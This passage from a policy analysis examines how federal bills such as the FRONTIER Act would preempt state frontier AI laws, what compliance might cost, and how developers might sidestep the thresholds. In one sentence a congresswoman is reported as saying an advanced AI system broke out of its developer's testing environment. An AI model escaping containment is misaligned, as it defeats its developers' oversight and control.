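Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", which could mean that the state passed the law after the federal act or that the duty goes beyond what federal law requires. The interpretation would determine whether states could still enforce their existing frontier AI laws.

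| State rule | If "new" means later than the federal act | If "new" means beyond federal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Existing framework and transparency rules | Survive | Survive only where federal law requires the same |
| 72-hour incident reports in New York and Illinois | Survive | Fall if the federal deadline is longer |
| Illinois's annual audits from 2028 | Probably survive, though companies' duty has not yet begun | Fall where they go beyond the federal audit |
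| Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois | Survive | Probably survive, because they are outside the three areas |
| Reporting rules that New York adds later | Fall | Fall if they add anything |

The sponsors want the bill to displace the existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 9 as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois statutes. But the word "new" ordinarily excludes laws already in force, and the bill omits the June draft's phrase "continue in effect." A judge might conclude that the sponsors dropped that phrase to spare existing laws, especially since courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state safety laws. A judge who gave more weight to the sponsors' wish for one national standard could rule that the bill displaces them. Congress could settle the question by defining or deleting "new."

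The bill could leave gaps if "new" means beyond federal requirements. The state rules could become unenforceable as soon as the president signed it, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal frameworks.

The federal bill could let some companies avoid the framework rules for longer. For example, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue that has trained a frontier model and spent $600 million on AI over three years is a large developer under all three states' laws. It would not be one under the federal bill, so it would no longer need a framework. The federal test would also cover some companies that the state laws do not, such as a start-up that has earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI.

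The bill's override of state laws has no expiry date. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If officials set them too high, fewer developers would have federal duties, and states might be unable to regulate the developers left out.

The bill would not settle the disputes over Colorado's and Minnesota's laws, because its three areas do not include discrimination or sexual images. It follows Bullock's advice that Congress should override state law only on the subjects it regulates itself, although the White House had asked it to override much more state law.

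### The Senate draft

By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on the Senate's own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

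The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published its text, so nobody could say whether the existing frontier laws would survive. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Effect on the frontier laws | How long | Federal replacement |
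|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Would have made them unenforceable | Ten years, later cut to five | None |
| June 2026 House draft | Laws on model development | Rules on testing before release would fall; others might survive | Three years | Frameworks, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act | Laws imposing "new" duties in three areas | Depends on the meaning of "new" | No end date | Frameworks, audits, emergency orders |
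| September 2026 Senate draft | State AI laws, scope unpublished | Unknown | Unknown | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, power to block models |

### Who supports preemption, and why

The White House and the House sponsors both want one national standard, but they disagree about how strict it should be. The White House has mainly stressed freedom to innovate and competition with other countries. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, several sponsors argued that the risks were urgent. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect start.

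The technology industry wants relief from state rules but does not welcome every federal replacement. NetChoice, a trade group, generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive" audits and feared that its data-sharing rules would expose trade secrets. The draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The FRONTIER Act kept licensed auditors only for very large developers, possibly as a concession to the industry.

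Safety groups opposed the June draft even though it included much of what they wanted. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding state laws. Congress's slowness strengthens these objections, because states can change their laws while a federal rule goes out of date.

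State politicians do not divide neatly by party on AI regulation. Lawmakers from both parties voted for Minnesota's ban, while Colorado's Democratic governor had doubts about his own state's AI law. Politicians can also support both state regulation and a federal standard. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed his state's frontier AI law while urging Congress to pass a similar one.

### After the November 2026 elections

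The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks the change could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Another moratorium without federal safety rules now looks very unlikely, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. The FRONTIER Act is more likely to return, since half its sponsors are Democrats, but the new majority could demand that states keep the right to pass stricter laws.

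Trump will still be president and can veto a bill that leaves states more power than he wants. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so in practice Democrats will need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

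## How far these records apply to frontier AI developers

Some lessons from payments, insurance and cannabis carry over to frontier AI, but others depend on conditions it lacks. Only a few companies build frontier models, they sell much the same model everywhere, and an accident could hurt people who have never used the model.

### How the four industries differ

| | Payments | Insurance | Cannabis | Frontier AI |
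|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | More than 2,400 in 2019, most with licences in a few states | Many, from one-state insurers to national groups | About 36,000 active licences, many held by small businesses | Probably a few dozen at most, able to spend about $100 million on a model |
| Can the product differ by state? | Easily | Home and car policies must; life policies need not | It must, because each state has its own supply | Access and paperwork can; the model can only at high cost |
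| Where harm falls | On customers | On policyholders, and on guaranty funds where the insurer sold policies | Mostly on users | Potentially on anyone |
| Who has the expertise | State examiners | State insurance departments | Private laboratories and some state ones | Developers and a small number of outside specialists |
| Federal law | Requires registration and punishes firms without a state licence | Gives way to state insurance law | Bans recreational sales and restricts medical ones | No binding frontier safety law by early December 2026 |
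| Who gains from state rules | State regulators, licensed firms, partner banks | Commissioners, agents, smaller insurers | Licence holders, state treasuries | State officials, safety groups, future auditors |

The estimates of how many companies are involved are low, but they are old. The Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule for advanced AI to cover between zero and 15 companies, according to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers that had trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of the states' threshold of 10^26. The number has probably grown since. An Epoch AI figure cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put growth in the computing power used to train frontier models at four- to fivefold a year. At that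 rate, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time.

Having few firms makes coordination easier, since three state offices could agree on a procedure with every large developer in a few meetings. It also means each developer pays a large share of the regulators' costs.

A frontier model is more like a car than a payments app because training a different version for one state would be very expensive, though a developer could easily file different paperwork there. If one large state regulated how developers build their models, they would probably follow its rule everywhere, as the California effect predicts.

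State officials will also find frontier AI harder to supervise than money transmission. An examiner can check whether a payments firm holds enough Treasury securities to cover what it owes. Nobody has an equally settled way to check that a model is safe. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes safety benchmarks as "contested and elusive". For now, officials must rely heavily on what developers and auditors tell them, much as cannabis regulators relied on private laboratories.

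Federal law gives the patchwork of state frontier AI laws less protection than the older patchworks had. The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects state insurance law, and Congress would have to lift its own ban on cannabis before it could create a national market. A federal frontier AI law faces no similar obstacle.

State frontier laws also have few defenders in the AI industry. Small insurers opposed a federal charter that would have helped their larger rivals, and cannabis licences protect growers from competitors in other states. State frontier laws give developers no such protection because they don't limit who may enter the market. The AI industry is therefore likely to be more united behind preemption than insurers were, though it disagrees about what should replace the state rules.

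### What compliance might cost

The closest estimate of a frontier developer's costs also comes from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He named no separate funder. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in an official California study he cites elsewhere, the work would cost $108,000 to $283,000 in the first year and $28,000 to $161,000 a year after that. Even at three times that wage, the highest figure would be less than 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

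Rinehart got these figures by asking large language models to read the bill and estimate the hours. He used the June 2025 version, which required outside audits and barred the release of unreasonably risky models. The final law does neither, so the estimate may be too high for New York today.

The method is also unreliable. When Rinehart asked three chatbots about the Commerce Department's proposed rule, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours in the first year, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. The department estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, which Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. If the rule had covered only five companies, the figure would have been 1,000 hours each. Three trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart calls his own estimates "heroic" and says official ones can be badly wrong in either direction.

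European estimates vary as much. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites one estimate of up to €400,000 for making an AI system comply with the EU's AI Act, and another of up to 17% of development costs. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 17% would be $17 million. The cost of writing a safety framework or an incident report shouldn't rise in proportion to training costs, so a fixed amount is a better guide to the cost of complying with the American state laws.

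Business groups have published much larger totals, but these do not measure the cost of differences between state laws. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, estimated that applying Colorado's since-repealed AI Act in every state could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They scaled up another group's projections for Colorado with a commercial economic model. Their calculation gives every state the same rule, so it estimates the cost of a strict national standard.

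The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would bring the federal government $561 billion in additional revenue. It based this figure on AI's expected benefits to the whole economy, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the cost of frontier safety laws.

### How the cost grows with each state

A simple calculation shows when the number of states matters. A payments firm with $5 million in annual revenue would pay about $4,000 a year for each state at the published prices for national licensing, with the set-up costs spread over five years. The calculation assumes that a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue spends $300,000 a year on each state, slightly more than Rinehart's highest first-year figure at the lawyers' wage. If the states used nearly the same text, the developer could reuse most of its work, so the last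 column assumes $300,000 for the first state and $30,000 for each additional one.

| | Payments firm | Developer, no reuse | Developer, shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | $12,000 (0.2% of revenue) | $900,000 (0.2%) | $360,000 (0.1%) |
| 10 states | $40,000 (0.8%) | $3 million (0.6%) | $570,000 (0.1%) |
| 50 states | $200,000 (4%) | $15 million (3%) | $1.8 million (0.4%) |
| 10 states, one of which requires a separate product | $90,000 (1.8%) | $18 million (3.6%) | $15.6 million (3.1%) |

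In the last row, one duty conflicts with the other states' rules, so the firm has to make a separate version of its product. The payments firm's $50,000 cost of adapting its app is an assumption. *Defending Compute Thresholds* puts the cost of training a model at the states' threshold at about $100 million, so adapting that model with 15% as much computing as its training used would cost about $15 million. That single duty would cost the developer as much as separate paperwork for all fifty states.

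None of the three frontier laws contains such a duty, but some state bills on other AI subjects would impose one. Dean Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional describes a Tennessee bill that would make it a serious felony to train a model that can act as a companion, so a developer could not comply through paperwork alone.

The table leaves out audit fees and the regulators' own costs. New York and Illinois divide the regulators' costs among the large developers. If an office cost $5 million a year and ten companies filed, each would owe $500,000, more than the paperwork costs in this example. Fifty such offices would cost each company $25 million, or 5% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a more ambitious regulator, a proposed state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, would cost tens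 of millions of dollars a year. Because so few companies would split these costs, states could save developers more by sharing an office than by standardizing their forms.

### Five ways around the state laws

*Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. When compliance costs are high, companies are tempted to escape as much of a law as they can, while heavy penalties encourage them to obey its letter. The European Union can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue. American state penalties are much smaller, so companies have less reason to worry about mistaking evasion for avoidance.

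**Moving headquarters** would do little to help a developer avoid these laws, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like the BitLicense, applies to out-of-state companies that serve New Yorkers. California defines developers by computing power and revenue, not location. The Legislative Analyst's Office said that the proposed commission might lead California companies to change their research or investment plans, but it considered the effect uncertain.

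**Withholding a model from a state** would work best in New York, where the whole act does not apply if nobody develops, deploys or operates the model there. The Illinois act has similar wording only in its section on company filings. A developer that blocked Illinois customers could stop filing, but the text doesn't excuse it from the framework, audit or incident rules. Illinois might still struggle to enforce those rules against a company with no connection to the state.

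Kraken left New York because it thought complying with the BitLicense cost more than its customers in the state were worth. A frontier developer that left would give up a very large market to save a few hundred thousand dollars in paperwork, and it would still have to comply with California's law. A developer would plausibly withdraw only if a state required changes to the model itself.

Developers can avoid more duties by **keeping a model for internal use**. They must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to a third party. Sharing it with an outside company mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, and in Illinois neither does sharing it mainly for research. The framework and risk summary requirements do cover internal models, but they apply only to large developers. A company with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model and use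 it privately without publishing anything about it. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers can stay below the thresholds in several ways. New York counts the computing power a developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that makes modest changes to someone else's model isn't covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes covering companies whose fine-tuning uses more than 15% of the original training computation. Splitting a training run between two firms probably wouldn't work, because New York and Illinois both treat a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person. But the two states' definitions don't mention the computing power one model uses to generate training data for another. A developer could train a smaller model on a larger one's output and argue that the smaller one falls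 below 10^26.

The revenue threshold is harder to avoid on purpose. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California counts affiliates' revenue, as the other two states do, so moving sales into a subsidiary doesn't lower the total. But an affiliate has to be under common control, so the revenue of a large minority investor doesn't count. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until 2028. A well-funded laboratory with few sales can still stay below the threshold for years.

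**Choosing a lenient auditor** is possible only in Illinois, since the other two states require no audit. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result, but it doesn't license auditors or stop a developer from replacing one after a critical report. An auditor that wants next year's contract therefore has the same reason to be lenient as a cannabis laboratory. The auditor is more exposed to scrutiny, though, because its report must explain its methods, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. Employees can also report problems that an auditor misses. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that large developers must send monthly updates on the investigation to employees who use the anonymous internal channel.

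Auditors check a developer against its own framework, so a developer may be able to do without a lenient auditor, since it can make a clean result more likely by promising less.

Legal commentary on the three laws doesn't describe any developer trying any of these routes. That is only weak evidence that developers won't, because only California's law is in force and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. Private use of a model would also leave little public trace.

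### What the states could borrow

A shared incident form would be the easiest improvement, because the three states already ask for nearly the same information. The financial-regulatory platform that Narayan proposes could carry the reports. New York may send incident reports to "other governmental entities", but Illinois names its own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which probably means agencies of Illinois. If so, the Illinois legislature might have to change the law before the state could forward a report to New York or California. A form that developers submit to all three states at once would avoid this problem.

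Joint examinations helped payments firms because dozens of regulators had been examining the same company. The frontier laws rely mainly on documents that developers write, so there are fewer examinations to combine. But if California or New York later required an audit, that state could accept the audit Illinois already requires. Otherwise a developer might have to pay three auditors to review the same framework.

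Accrediting state regulators makes less sense at this stage. It worked in insurance because if a state lost its accreditation, other states could subject its insurers to repeated examinations. Frontier AI regulators have no routine examinations to waive, so losing accreditation would have no consequences for a state. Accreditation would become useful if several states let one office supervise developers for all of them.

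An official model law would build on the existing common text. It could correct the definition of stolen model weights in one draft and give the states a way to amend their laws together. Without a model law, the states will review their laws on different schedules. California's annual recommendations on definitions begin by January 2027. New York's office must suggest any changes to its law from January 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same from January 2029. The states could also extend their laws to different kinds of company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier rules in America and Europe are more alike in their methods than in whom they regulate. California's earlier SB 1047, which never became law, would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers.

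Congress could also set a deadline, as it did for insurance agents' licences in 1999. It could require every state with a frontier law to accept a common incident report and common definitions by then, and apply a federal rule in any state that refused. The 1999 target was based on the number of states, which let California, Florida and New York stay out. Such a target would be a poor choice for frontier laws, since only three states have them.

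States could also recognise commitments that developers make elsewhere. A separate Illinois bill would treat some developers as complying with part of its safety rules if they agreed to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or reached a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Illinois could then reduce duplicate work without waiting for Congress, but it would be relying on standards it doesn't control.

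All of these options depend on state offices that understand what developers send them. An office needs people who can:

- read a test of a model's capabilities and notice what it leaves out
- judge whether a company's defences against the theft of model weights are credible
- investigate a cyberattack or a loss of control quickly enough to warn other agencies
- decide whether a federal standard is equivalent to the state's own

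Financial examiners and emergency planners have some of these skills, but few have all of them. Even a broader and less technical law needs staff. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* reports that Virginia would have had to hire at least three enforcement officers under a high-risk AI bill that the governor vetoed. Three state offices competing for the same few specialists would probably do worse than one shared technical team. The states could split the cost of that team and keep their separate powers to sue.

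Illinois has tried to meet part of this need by requiring developers to hire outside experts. The International Center for Law & Economics, writing about New York's original bill, warned that a shortage of auditors could delay new models. The NYU Stern Center replies that Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage more people to enter the field. Virginia is studying a possible system of licensed verifiers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

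### Is the patchwork already harmful?

Critics of state AI laws say that the differences between them already cost companies money. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that states define AI differently and that each adds its own assessments, reports and audits. It says a proposed Nebraska law was vague enough to cover spreadsheets. Similarly, Ball found several competing approaches to algorithmic pricing and to AI transparency in the bills of early 2026, and thought that almost all the bills would affect people outside the state that passed them. He doubts that Congress could override such laws one subject at a time.

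Small companies say the burden will fall on them. A representative of The App Association, a trade group, wrote in an S&P Global article that a patchwork threatens to "impose heavy costs on small businesses". Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third would use AI less if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers describe fears and intentions, not measured costs.

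Hayden (2026) wrote *Patchwork or Consensus?* for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants states to remain free to protect children online. He found that only 33 of the 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 placed specific duties on those who develop or use AI. Those 33 laws came from 12 states. Many of the others funded research or training, or set up studies of how state agencies might use AI. He concluded that the states share similar concerns and that there is no dangerous patchwork, although he accepts that a narrow federal override could be useful.

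The number of bills exaggerates the problem too. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, reports that nearly 400 of about 1,500 bills in a widely used database had nothing to do with AI. Of the 1,116 AI-related bills introduced from 2020 to 2025, 175 became law. That total is lower than Hayden's even though it covers more years, so the two counts must use different definitions of an AI law.

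Hayden's evidence is better than a count of bills, but it stops before the 2026 sessions that worried Ball. Even a few laws can be expensive if one conflicts with the rest. Still, the argument that state frontier safety laws are already causing harm is weak, because the three laws largely match and mainly bind very large companies. None of them imposes duties on a coffee shop that uses a chatbot. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has a more relevant complaint about Illinois. It expects the state's undefined and potentially expensive audits to take money away from research. That cost is real, but it hasn't begun yet, and a federal audit requirement would impose it too.

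### When harm crosses state lines

When a money transmitter fails, most of the people who lose money are its customers, and each state can protect the customers who live there. An AI-assisted biological attack could kill people in states that have no frontier law. A state may therefore have too little reason to prevent harm that would mostly occur elsewhere, and too little information to assess it. On this view, evidence from consumer protection is irrelevant to catastrophic risk.

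The objection matters less for costs and avoidance than for protection. Where the victims of an accident would live doesn't affect a developer's filing costs or its ability to withhold a model from New York. The lessons about repeated paperwork, shared forms and lenient auditors still apply.

In insurance, some states put people elsewhere at risk by regulating captive reinsurers lightly. That is a closer comparison for frontier AI than ordinary payments licensing, and a reason not to let a developer's home state supervise it for everyone. The home state would collect the taxes, but most of the people at risk would live somewhere else.

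Strict rules can also affect people in other states. A developer will probably use one safety framework for the whole country, so any protection that California's law provides also reaches people in Idaho. States might still do too little, because each pays for its own enforcement but gets only part of the benefit. New York and Illinois have reduced that problem by charging developers for the cost of the state programs.

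The spread of harm across state lines is a good argument for a federal minimum standard, which would protect people from harm that originates in the laxest states. It doesn't by itself justify a federal limit on how strict states can be, because a stricter state doesn't endanger its neighbours. The case for such a limit needs other grounds, such as conflicting duties, compliance costs or national security.

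The objection applies most strongly to the question of whether state oversight works. Payments and insurance regulators learned from many failures that were small enough to repair. Surety bonds could cover the small sums Sigue's customers lost, but no bond or $1 million penalty could compensate for a catastrophe. AI regulators cannot wait for several catastrophes to find out whether their audits prevent them. They will have to learn from near misses, including the thefts of model weights that the state laws do not require developers to report.
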